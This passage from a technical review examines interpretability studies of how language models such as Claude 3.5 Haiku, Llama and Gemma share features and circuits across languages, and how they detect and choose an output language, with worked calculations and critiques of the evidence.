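The crossover point was also fairly consistent across the three languages. In the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, by comparison, features for California and Georgia changed the answer at 2 times their natural strength, while features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, none of which is a US state, were set to 8 times. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the second group fits less naturally into the circuit for the original prompt. By the same reasoning, if the synonym features had belonged to an English circuit, they should have needed a higher setting in French and Chinese than in English.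 They didn't, so the change of language doesn't seem to be what made the intervention difficult.

### Replacing "small" with "hot"

To change the operand, the researchers first traced the English antonym prompt again with "hot" in place of "small". Many features on these two tokens seem to respond simply to the word itself, but the graphs indicated that features for size or heat had the most influence on the answer, so the researchers used those. When they replaced the size features with the heat features on "small", "petit" and 小, the answers changed to "cold", "froid" and a Chinese word for "cold".

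This test needed much weaker interventions. The size features were set to −0.5 times their normal activation, and the heat features to 1.5 times their activation on the English "hot" prompt. The heat features were still above their natural level, but far closer to it than in the synonym experiment, so there is less reason to suspect that the model was responding to abnormal activity.

This intervention also left the model more steps to complete. The inserted features represented heat, so the model still had to apply the antonym operation to get from heat to cold, then find the French or Chinese word. The "say large" groups fell to between 0% and 12% of their normal activity, and groups that promote "cold" appeared instead. Every other group reported in the diagrams stayed between 99% and 110%. The antonym group's stability is informative here because the group comes after the features that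 the researchers changed and could have responded to them. The model still computed an opposite, but of "hot" instead of "small".

In the French runs, the researchers measured the probability of only the first token of each new answer, which is "f" for "froid" and "min" for "minuscule". A high probability for "f" is by itself weak evidence for "froid", because many French words begin with that letter. The English and Chinese results make it much more plausible that the "f" was the start of "froid".

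These results are hard to explain if each language has a wholly separate circuit, because heat features from an English prompt would then have nothing to connect to in the Chinese circuit.

The swap results are easier to reconcile with a model that translates everything into English. If Haiku turned "petit" into the English "small" before looking for its opposite, English features for "hot" or "synonym" would work in the French prompt too, and the model would then translate the result back into French. The substitutes always came from English prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues describe no swap of meaning that inserted features from a French or Chinese prompt into an English one. The choice of words doesn't help rule out translation either, since "small", "petit" and 小 match closely, unlike "light", which has two French equivalents.

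The synonym answers are weak evidence that the model doesn't just work out the answer in English and translate it. In English the model answered "little". The usual French translation is "petit", but in French the model answered "minuscule". But "petit" was already in the question, so the model may have rejected it at the last moment to avoid repetition, and a model that translates could do that too.

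### What 20 of 27 and 10 of 27 mean

Lindsey and colleagues call the "small", antonym and "say large" feature groups multilingual because the passages that most strongly activate their features come from many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features were active on all three prompts. However, only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The first number counts activity, and the second counts influence. A feature can be active on a prompt and still contribute so little to the answer that pruning removes it. Every feature in a graph is active on that prompt, so the 10 must be among the 20. The 27 features therefore divide as follows:

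| Features | Active on all three prompts | In all three pruned graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no |

Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 (74%) respond to the question in all three languages. This is good evidence against separate features for each language, but it isn't an estimate of how much of the whole circuit is shared, because the researchers had already selected the 27 as members of multilingual groups and the count excludes the language-specific groups. Some of the 27 may also respond to any text that ends with a quotation mark, so it would help to know how many are active on an unrelated prompt that ends with one.

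The 7 features that weren't active on all three prompts are less multilingual than their groups' labels suggest, at least on this question. Some may respond to only two of the languages. Others may respond so weakly in one language that they fall below the transcoder's threshold, and it sets them to zero.

The 10 features in all three graphs, or 37%, are those that influence the answer enough to survive pruning each time. The low percentage means that the model relies on somewhat different features in each language, even when the shared ones are active. Lindsey and colleagues note that the set of influential features "varies quite a bit by prompt". But the figure also depends partly on the pruning threshold. A feature just above the threshold in English and just below it in Chinese would be missing from the Chinese graph, even if its influence was nearly the same in both languages. A looser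 threshold can't lower the count of features in all three graphs and would probably raise it, up to a maximum of 20.

In its plain-language account, Anthropic writes that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activate in the different languages. This is a fair description of the 20 but leaves out the 10, and a reader could easily conclude that the three circuits use their shared parts in the same way. The evidence supports the looser claim that related groups of features do the same job in each language while individual features vary in importance. The interventions are consistent with this because they changed whole groups at once, and would have worked even if a different member of the group mattered most in each language.

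### The same question in Llama, neuron by neuron

All of these results come from one company's model and transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, building circuits from the model's own MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder.

Although most neurons respond to several unrelated things, Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work underrated them because it measured the output of an MLP layer, where the contributions of individual neurons are already mixed together. When they measured the neurons' activations instead, the circuits for a grammar task were about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on that task almost completely. Neurons also leave no reconstruction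 error, since they are part of the original model.

The attribution method resembles the one for Haiku. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the non-linear part of each neuron as constants, and then calculates

$$\text{Attr}_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial v(x)}.$$

Here $v(x)$ is the activation of neuron $v$ on prompt $x$, and $m(x)$ is the sum of the five highest logits. The derivative measures how much that sum would rise if the neuron became slightly more active. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because those neurons appeared in every circuit they traced, whatever the task.

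The antonym study used 54 prompts, covering six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. The English prompts have the form "What is the opposite of big?", followed by "Answer:" for the model to complete.

They looked for neurons that encode the language of the prompt, the word in question (which they call the concept), or the scale to which the word belongs, such as temperature (the attribute). To find them they used a measure called AUROC:

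$$\text{AUROC}(v) = P\left(\text{Attr}_v(x^+) > \text{Attr}_v(x^-)\right).$$

For French, $x^+$ is a random French prompt and $x^-$ is a random prompt in another language. There are 6 French prompts and 48 others, so there are 288 pairs. If a neuron has the higher attribution on the French prompt in 270 of these pairs, its AUROC for French is 270/288, or about 0.94. A neuron unrelated to French would have an AUROC of around 0.5, and one that consistently counts against the model's most likely answers on French prompts would have an AUROC close to 0. Arora and colleagues examined neurons with AUROCs of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

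Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, and tens encoded the concept or attribute. The language neurons occurred at every depth but were far more common in the final layers. The concept neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons were only in the middle layers.

Some of the concept and attribute neurons closely fit the idea of shared meaning. One in layer 16 has an automatic description that mentions "hot" and its variants, and its AUROC for "hot" is 1.000. Its average attribution was 1.66% on the nine prompts about "hot" and 0.00% on the rest. A neuron in layer 14, whose description mentions the unit °C, separates the temperature prompts from the others equally well. The description of a layer 2 neuron for "cold" includes both German and Spanish words. These single units of the original model have the same role in nine languages and several scripts,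 so the shared meanings in Haiku are unlikely to be merely a by-product of how Anthropic trained its transcoder.

The contrast between hundreds and tens doesn't show what proportion of the circuit is language-specific. The six prompts in each language are identical except for one word, so any neuron that responds to the fixed wording will separate that language from the others perfectly. For example, one English neuron with an AUROC of 1.000 responds to the word "Answer", and a German neuron with the same score responds to "Ant", presumably the start of "Antwort". Both are in the model's first layer and may only detect a piece of text. A concept neuron has to meet a much stricter requirement, because it must respond to translations in all nine languages.

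The concept label also can't distinguish a neuron that represents "big" in the question from one that promotes the answer "small". The answer to "big" is always "small", so both neurons will have equally high scores for "big". The neuron with the strongest average attribution for "big" is in layer 27 of the model's 32, and its description refers to phrases for small or medium things. It looks more like one of Haiku's "say X" features than a representation of the word in the question.

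Some neurons are also hard to interpret. The strongest one for "hot" has an AUROC of 1.000 and an average attribution of 5.20%, but according to its automatic description it responds to the word "is". The description may be poor, or the neuron may have several functions, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that encodes the antonym relation across all the prompts, although in their study of state capitals they had found an important neuron for capitals that was active on every prompt. The closest candidate in their tables is described as responding to tokens that suggest duality or contrast. Its average attribution was 0.00% on the size prompts and negative on the speed prompts, so it can't be a general antonym neuron. They also found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they report no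 swaps for the antonym prompts, so this part of the study doesn't test whether the operation, operand and language can change independently.

Not finding an antonym neuron in Llama doesn't necessarily mean that it works differently from Haiku. In Haiku, a group of features performs the operation, and each feature could correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Antonym neurons were also harder to find than the others because every prompt asked for an antonym, so there were no synonym prompts for comparison. And if Llama's antonym neurons work by redirecting attention, as Haiku's antonym features seem to, the method would attribute little of the answer to them because, like the method used on Haiku, it holds attention patterns fixed.

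## How much is shared, by depth, model size, task and language

The antonym circuits come from a single question about a very common adjective. To see whether languages also share features on ordinary text, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations.

### Overlap between translated paragraphs

They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features in one layer for two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

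$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the English version activates 400 features in some layer, the French version activates 500, and 300 of these are the same. The union contains 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 features, so the overlap is 300/600 = 0.5. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. With 400 and 500 features, it can't exceed 400/500 = 0.8, even if the French version activates all of the English version's features.

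Some features, such as those for commas or the ends of sentences, are active on almost any text and would raise the overlap between any two paragraphs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an English paragraph about volcanoes and a French one about tax law had an overlap of 0.2, only the overlap above 0.2 between a text and its translation would be evidence that the model represents them alike.

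Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more often active on both versions of a paragraph. This fits the antonym graphs, in which shared features lie between language-specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues show the overlap only in a chart, and their text describes how it changes with depth but doesn't give the percentage of features shared.

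The measure doesn't account for how strongly or how often a feature is active. A feature that responds weakly to one word counts as much as one that is active throughout the paragraph. The measure also counts some similarities that have little to do with meaning. An English paragraph and its French translation usually contain the same names and numerals, spelled the same way. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs doesn't correct for this, because those paragraphs mention different people and dates. Chinese normally writes foreign names in its own characters, so the two pairs that include Chinese are the cleaner test. Claude's translations may also follow the original more closely than a human translator's would, which could raise the overlap for all three pairs.

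### The comparison with a smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same test on a smaller model and found less overlap than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that don't share an alphabet.

English and French have many similar words, such as "volcano" and "volcan", so a model could activate some of the same features on both just because the spelling overlaps. Spelling can hardly explain shared features between English and Chinese, so the larger gain for these pairs suggests that Haiku matches texts by meaning more often than the smaller model does. Part of the gain could also come from better Chinese. A model that processes Chinese poorly will activate few of the same features on a Chinese paragraph as on the English original, regardless of how it represents different languages.

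The best-known figure for this gain comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers in which Anthropic writes that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. The summary doesn't specify the layer, the language pair or whether Anthropic subtracted the overlap of unrelated paragraphs. Lindsey and colleagues give no such figure in their description of the test.

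The factor by which sharing increases depends on these details. In an invented example, every text activates 500 features, and the overlap between translations doubles from 0.2 in the smaller model to 0.4 in Haiku. About 167 of the 500 features (33%) are then common to both texts in the smaller model, and about 286 (57%) in Haiku, so the proportion of shared features rises by a factor of only 1.7. If unrelated paragraphs had an overlap of 0.1 in both models, the excess over that baseline would triple, from 0.1 to 0.3. "More than twice" could be right on one of these measures and wrong on another, so it is safer to cite the increase than the factor.

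The test also compares only two models, each with its own transcoder, so part of the gain could come from the transcoders.

### Small models trained on five languages

Harrasse and colleagues (November 2025, revised February 2026) controlled the mix of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in their training data. They trained four 12-layer models on web text and four 4-layer models, each with about 68.5 million parameters, on simple stories translated into all five languages. Within each group, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each model's training text, and the other four languages split the rest equally.

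The 12-layer models each learned from about 3.55 billion tokens. The model trained on 90% English text had only about 89 million tokens for each of the other languages, but it still predicted text in those languages fairly well. This is further evidence against wholly separate circuits for each language.

Harrasse and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of activity from each language. They considered this necessary for a fair comparison, because a transcoder trained mostly on English would favour features for English. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they took a sample of 600,000 short sequences, divided equally between the five languages, and counted the sequences in which the feature was active at least once. If $p_l$ is the share of these sequences that are in language $l$, the feature's score is the normalised entropy

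$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. For a feature with 90% of its activity in English and 10% in French, the sum is −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.325 with natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives 0.20. Other cases work out as follows:

| Where the feature is active | Score |
|---|---|
| English only | 0 |
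| 90% English, 10% French | 0.20 |
| Half English, half French | 0.43 |
| Four languages equally | 0.86 |
| All five languages equally | 1 |

The researchers also calculated the score from only the 100 sequences on which each feature was most active. A feature that responds strongly to French and faintly to everything else would score low on this version and high on the other. Both versions showed a similar pattern across layers.

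In the 12-layer models, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. The same curve appeared with every proportion of English, and also in Llama-3.2-1B, which they included for comparison. Their result agrees with the test on Haiku, even though the models, transcoders and measure were different.

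The two measures also have different weaknesses. A feature that responds to full stops in all five languages has an entropy score of 1, although it isn't evidence of shared meaning. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs would discount that feature. However, the entropy score doesn't depend on translations, so names and numerals that a text shares with its translation can't inflate it.

The averages weight features by how often they are active, so a feature active on a tenth of all tokens counts 100 times as much as one active on a thousandth. A few very common features can therefore strongly affect a layer's average, and the late layers contain language features that are active on most tokens in their language. These few features may cause much of the fall near the output, so the fall needn't mean that most late features belong to one language.

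Some sharing also begins earlier than the curve suggests. In several graphs, first-layer features linked words with the same meaning in different languages. This happened when the tokeniser kept the words whole, so the model didn't have to combine several tokens to recognise them.

In the 4-layer models, the scores were similar in all layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall may appear only in models above a certain size. This is plausible, since a 4-layer model has few layers between those that process the input and those that prepare the output. But the 4-layer models were also trained on simpler text, with fewer than half as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the data. The flat curve shows only that the layers differ little in how multilingual their features are, and features could still be shared across languages.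 Training 4-layer and 12-layer models on the same text would be a better test.

### From concepts to grammar

Most languages have a word for "small", but they differ far more in grammar. Chinese has no articles, while French speakers must choose between "le" and "la" based on the noun's gender. A model that represents meanings in a form shared across languages might still need language-specific circuits for such choices.

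Harrasse and colleagues found some evidence of this in their attribution graphs. They traced sentences whose next word carries meaning, such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", and sentences whose next word is a function word, such as "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), which obviously continues with "de". The middle layers generally contained multilingual groups of features, but the circuits for determiners, which include articles, remained largely language-specific.

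Other grammatical categories do seem to have shared representations. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. Harrasse and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models encode grammatical structure in feature directions common to several languages. A common direction for the plural, for example, would be useful in any language that distinguishes singular from plural, even if the endings vary. But finding such a direction doesn't show that the model computes it the same way in each language or uses it for the same purpose.

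*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) examined these steps in English and Spanish for subject–verb agreement, the rule that requires "the boy sings" but "the boys sing". It studied Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In both languages, one attention head was mainly responsible for writing a signal for the subject's number into the residual stream at the last position. A small set of neurons in the final MLP layers read this signal and promoted the singular or plural verb.

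The signal was a direction in the residual stream, and the model used the same direction for English and Spanish. When the researchers used the direction they had found in English to intervene on Spanish sentences, the predicted Spanish verb changed between singular and plural. This causal effect is stronger evidence of sharing than overlap alone. They also found signs of similar behaviour in other Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 models. However, English and Spanish are related languages that both mark number on the verb, so the result doesn't show what a model does with languages that differ more.

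### Subject–verb agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended this question to 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the forms they tested, the present-tense verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. Swedish, for example, uses "talar" with every pronoun. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own ending, as in "she speaks".

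The researchers wrote prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. For example, Spanish "meto" (I put) and "metes" (you put) qualify if the tokeniser splits them into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", because the model then only has to choose the ending. They also discarded every prompt the model got wrong.

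To find the attention heads that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with "yo" ("I") and stored the output of every head. They then ran it on the same prompt with "tú" ("you"), replaced the output of one head with the stored one, and measured how far this moved the prediction back towards the "yo" form. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the ending that belongs to "yo" minus the logit of the ending that belongs to "tú". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the head's score is

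$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{tú}}}{\Delta_{\text{yo}} - \Delta_{\text{tú}}}.$$

Suppose "o" is ahead by 4 on the "yo" prompt and behind by 2 on the "tú" prompt, and replacing the head puts it ahead by 1 on the "tú" prompt. The score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so this head alone restores half of the difference. Scoring every head this way gives a map of the heads involved in agreement for that language. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and calculated the correlation between the maps of two languages, always within the same model.

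Among the languages that mark agreement, the average correlation was 0.59. It varied with the forms they compared:

| Forms compared | Average correlation, by direction of patching |
|---|---|
| "I" and "you" (singular) | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| "he" and "they" | 0.54 and 0.56 |
| "we" and "they" | 0.52 and 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.59 would mean that the map for one language accounts for about 35% of the variation in the map for another. This is far more than one would expect from separate machinery, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The correlation varied widely between individual pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The similarity wasn't confined to a few closely related languages.

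The score $M$ can't be calculated for Swedish, because "talar" is the correct answer to both prompts and there is no difference to restore. For comparisons with such languages, Gidi and colleagues instead measured how much each replacement raised the logit of the correct word. On this measure, two languages that mark agreement were much more similar to each other than to a language that doesn't. In all six models, English was closer to the agreement-marking languages when the comparison involved the third person singular than when both English forms were the same. They conclude that sharing depends more on whether the language requires the same grammatical operation than on which language the model is processing.

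The English result supports this conclusion best because the language stays constant. But part of the difference could come from the measure. When "speak" is the correct word for both prompts, replacing a head can do little except make that word slightly more likely. The resulting map may be mostly noise, and a noisy map correlates poorly with any other, even if the model uses the same heads. This would also help explain why the languages without agreement had low similarity to each other.

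Gidi and colleagues also checked what the heads attend to. In languages with agreement, the important heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. When a head ranked in the top 20 for two languages, its attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of about 0.93. That number is less impressive than it looks, because each profile consists of only three shares, for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" usually receives most of the attention. If the measure is cosine similarity, even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement, which the researchers describe as clearly different, have a similarity of 0.98.

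The study covers attention heads but not MLPs, so it leaves out the neurons that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found at the end of the circuit. An explicit prompt for a conjugation is also unlike normal writing, where the subject may be several words away from its verb.

The results on model size are less clear-cut than the comparison between Haiku and the smaller model. Gidi and colleagues compared 12 models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The similarity between languages rose with size in some model families, but levelled off or hardly changed in others. Better accuracy in a language didn't reliably go with more sharing, and further training to follow instructions had no consistent effect.

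These results don't contradict the test on Haiku, which counted features of every kind on general text. Gidi and colleagues studied one simple task and included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so a larger model had less opportunity to show an advantage. But the results do mean that larger models don't always share more. The researchers also found that in one BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, the similarity tended to increase between training steps 1,000 and 300,000. The model apparently developed many of its shared mechanisms during training, at different times for different pairs of languages.

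### Same components, different signals

Studies that compare circuits between languages can seem to disagree. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares English and Chinese circuits. Later researchers cite it both as evidence that a model uses the same components for a prompt and its translation, and as evidence that findings in one language don't always carry over to another.

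Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Their 800 prompts covered English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four scenarios and two name orders. They tested mGPT, an open multilingual model, and Gemma-2 2B.

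Their method, ACC++, traces why an attention head attends to a particular token, which the attribution graphs for Haiku leave out. A head compares the vector $x_d$ at its own position with the vector $x_s$ at an earlier position by means of a matrix, which the researchers split into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

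Each pair of directions is a channel through which earlier components of the model can influence the head. A signal is what one of these components writes into one channel. The method removes signals, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attends to the token. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. The method needs no transcoder, but it doesn't explain what caused an MLP to write a signal.

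The researchers first counted components and found that the circuits for all four languages used mostly the same heads and MLPs. They then described each circuit as a set of signals and defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their intersection over union, the overlap measure that Lindsey and colleagues applied to features. When they grouped the circuits by distance, the Gemma-2 2B circuits clustered by language.

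Both results can be true because a head can do the same job with different inputs. In an invented example, the circuits for an English and a French prompt contain the same 20 heads, so their overlap in heads is 1. Each circuit has 60 signals, and the two share 40 of them, so their overlap in signals is 40/80 = 0.5. Two English prompts share 45 of their 60 signals, an overlap of 45/75 = 0.6. Because 0.6 is more than 0.5, a clustering program will separate the English prompts from the French ones, even though the English and French circuits share every head and two-thirds of their signals. A clear division into clusters shows that circuits differ more between languages than within them, but not that the difference is large.

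The signals an attention head relies on also vary within a single language. In GPT-2, Franco and colleagues compared English sentences that name the recipient first with those that name them second. The same head moved the recipient's name to the output in both cases. When the recipient came second, the head relied on a signal that was automatically described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient came first, that signal did not help, and the head used more general cues about sentence structure.

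In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so a Spanish and a French prompt with the same order tended to have more similar circuits than two Spanish prompts with different orders. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not group by name order. Some of the clustering by language may come from the prompts themselves, since the researchers chose names that sound natural in each language, and a circuit for "Mary" may differ slightly from one for another name.

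Circuits also differed more between languages that were further apart in syntax and ancestry. Franco and colleagues compared the distances between circuits with the distances between languages in URIEL+, a database of linguistic features. In Gemma-2 2B, circuit distance had a correlation of 0.80 with differences in syntax and 0.84 with distance in the family tree of languages. In mGPT, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.88. The other four kinds of distance they tested in Gemma-2 2B, including geography and sound systems, showed no significant correlation.

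Four languages give only six pairs, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The choice of languages weakens the evidence further. Spanish, French and Portuguese are all Romance languages, so three pairs are between close relatives and the other three all include English. If English differed from the other languages for any reason, that alone could produce a high correlation. Adding German and Dutch would help, because English would then have close relatives in the comparison too.

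## How the model detects a language and chooses the one it answers in

A model that represents "large" the same way in every language still has to determine which language to answer in. The antonym prompts don't specify the language, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer it from the text.

### The language path in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku's first few layers, at the prompt's final token, that indicate the prompt's language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in text of a particular language, and others to the start of a document in a particular language. For each language, the researchers grouped both kinds together as language-detection features.

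Features for the start of a document are active on the last token of the antonym prompts, presumably because each prompt is a single short sentence and its last token is still close enough to the start. Halfway through a long French article these features would probably be inactive, and the model would have to detect the language from other evidence. The full French graph suggests that Haiku also uses other words in the prompt as evidence.

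The detection features activate output features such as "say large in French", which raise the logit of "grand". These output features need both the language from the detection features and the meaning from the shared features, because the meaning alone would also fit "large" or 大, and the language alone would fit any French word.

In its summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the last step as translating the concept of largeness into the language of the question. But in these prompts the question, the quoted adjective and the expected answer are all in the same language, so the graphs alone can't show whether the answer follows the language of the question or that of the adjective. A mixed prompt, such as an English question about the opposite of "petit", would help to separate the two.

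### What "equivariant" means here

The invariant parts of Haiku's circuits stay the same when someone translates the prompt, while the equivariant parts change in a matching way. Let $x$ be the English prompt and $T(x)$ its French version. If $a_{\text{small}}$ is the activity of the "small" features, and $q_{\text{En}}$ and $q_{\text{Fr}}$ are the activity of the English and French quotation-mark features, then ideally

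$$a_{\text{small}}(T(x)) = a_{\text{small}}(x), \qquad q_{\text{Fr}}(T(x)) = q_{\text{En}}(x).$$

The first equation describes an invariant part because the same features appear on both sides, and the second describes an equivariant part because its features differ but have the same role. The connections should match as well, so French quotation-mark features should promote French output features, and Chinese ones should promote Chinese output features. Lindsey and colleagues use "equivariant" for this match in roles, and don't claim that the activations are numerically equal. English is a partial exception, because its quotation-mark features mainly affect the answer indirectly.

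A model with wholly separate circuits could also be equivariant, since translating the prompt would switch it from one complete circuit to another. But in Haiku's graphs, the language-specific parts connect to shared ones. If the graphs are right, a researcher should be able to replace the French detection features with the Chinese ones and get a Chinese answer to the French question.

### Replacing the detection features

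Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing one language's group of detection features with another's, without changing the prompt. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language, so the swap left the operation and the operand intact. Together with the experiments that changed those two parts, this is good evidence that Haiku handles operation, operand and language separately, at least on this question.

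The result also clarifies Anthropic's phrase about the language of the question. After the swap, the question is still written in the original language, but the model answers in the language that the detection features represent. In ordinary use the two languages match, because the words of the question determine which detection features are active.

As with the other interventions, the change in the final answer is the best evidence, because the new signal has to outweigh all the other cues from the original words.

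Like the other swaps, this one doesn't rule out translation through English, because the detection features could set the language of the final translation.

A one-word answer also doesn't show what would happen in longer text. After producing 大 in response to the French prompt, the model would append it and run again. The new final token would have its own detection features, computed from mostly French text ending in one Chinese character. The model might well close the quotation mark and continue in French. Keeping it in Chinese might require repeating the swap at every token, and features for opening quotation marks may not be the right ones to change mid-sentence.

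A single adjective requires hardly any grammar, so the swap doesn't show whether the detection features also control word order in a Chinese or French paragraph, or articles and agreement in a French one. The language of a single word can also be ambiguous between English and French, since "grand" is also an English word and "large" is also a French word, meaning "wide". The swaps that involve Chinese avoid this problem.

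Hanna and colleagues suppressed Gemma-2 2B's Spanish features, and the model continued in English. This experiment is closer to a test on running text, but it removed a language instead of inserting one.

### Features that are active on most of a language's tokens

Harrasse and colleagues also looked for the source of the output language in the small models they had trained on five languages. Many of the language-specific features in the early layers responded to a particular token rather than to the language. On the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "*, some early features indicated the output language after a quotation mark, as in Haiku, but these features didn't appear consistently on other prompts. This suggests that the quotation-mark features are a cue for one kind of text and a model needs something more general to stay in one language.

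Their candidate is a small set of features in the late layers. In the model trained on equal amounts of each language, a few features per language were active on 50% to 100% of that language's tokens. If French makes up a fifth of the text, a feature active on half of the French tokens and nowhere else is active on 10% of all tokens, which is far more often than a typical transcoder feature. Most of the features active on more than 5% of all tokens were active mainly on one language.

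The tokens on which these features stayed inactive were mostly at the beginning of a sequence, where the language can be unclear. This was especially true of English, French and German. For example, a text that begins with "Die" could be English or German, and the next word usually shows which. Some of the language features were also more active towards the end of a sequence. Both patterns make sense if the model's confidence about the language increases as it processes more words.

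The researchers counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the sequences that activated it were in that language. This is loose, because up to half of those sequences can be in other languages. They also report that, in the model trained on equal amounts of each language, the sets of language-specific features overlap by 89% on average between pairs of non-English languages. That can't follow from this definition, because a feature can count as specific to two languages only if its sequences are split exactly evenly between them. The overlap figures must come from some other calculation, and are poor evidence of how specific the features are.

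In the attribution graphs, the late language features can be read linearly from early-layer features and the input tokens. Attribution graphs are linear by construction, so the early origin of these edges is more informative than their linearity. Information about the language seems to reach the late layers without depending on the multilingual features in the middle. However, cross-layer transcoders shorten such paths, so the original models may pass the information along layer by layer.

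Harrasse and colleagues then tested whether the late features control the output. They set one language's late features to zero and added another's, using the activations from a translated version of the prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They usually had to change more features or try a range of strengths to make it the top-ranked token.

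This is a weaker effect than a change of language. The tokeniser has 119,547 tokens, so a word could rise from 2,000th place to fifth and the model would still most likely produce something else. The paper's conclusion that these interventions "can reliably shift" the output language therefore goes further than the results it describes. Those results show that the late features have a causal influence on the language, but other parts of the model evidently contribute too.

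The same researchers also traced translation prompts in the larger Llama-3.2-1B, including "English: Flower, Français:". Language-specific groups of output features were again active in the late layers. This extends the account to a case where the answer and the word being translated are in different languages, although the last thing the model processes before answering is still a single French label.

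### How the two accounts fit together

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small five-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features that the researchers replaced | language detection, in the first few layers | language features in the late layers |
| Where these features are active | after an opening quotation mark, or near the start of a document | on 50% to 100% of a language's tokens |
| Effect of the swap | the answer changes language | the new language's word rises in the ranking, but usually needs further changes to come first |

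The two accounts could describe different stages of one path. Early features would detect the language from cues in the text, and late features would use the result to favour words in that language. This broadly fits Llama 3.1 8B, where Arora and colleagues found neurons that encode the language at every depth, with by far the most in the final layers.

The two kinds of late features are not the same, though. "Say large in French" combines a meaning with a language, while a feature active on nearly every French token can mark only the language. A model could use both. In an invented example, shared features add 4 to the logits of both "grand" and 大. A general French feature adds 3 to every French word, and "say large in French" adds another 4 to "grand". Replacing features on the French prompt would then have these effects:

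| | "grand" | 大 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 4 |
| General French feature replaced with its Chinese counterpart | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Early detection features replaced | 4 | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 |

Replacing only the general feature brings 大 much closer to "grand", but "grand" still ranks higher because "say large in French" is still active. Replacing the early features changes both kinds of late feature, so 大 ranks higher. This would explain why the swap worked better in Haiku.

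Other explanations are possible. Haiku is a far more capable model, and the researchers may have used stronger interventions on it. It may also have general language features that the simplified diagrams omit. Running both swaps on the same model and prompts would separate the effect of the layer from that of the model.

### Writing Spanish while calling it French

A person can speak fluent Spanish without thinking of the word "Spanish". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined whether a similar distinction exists in Anthropic's later models, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default.

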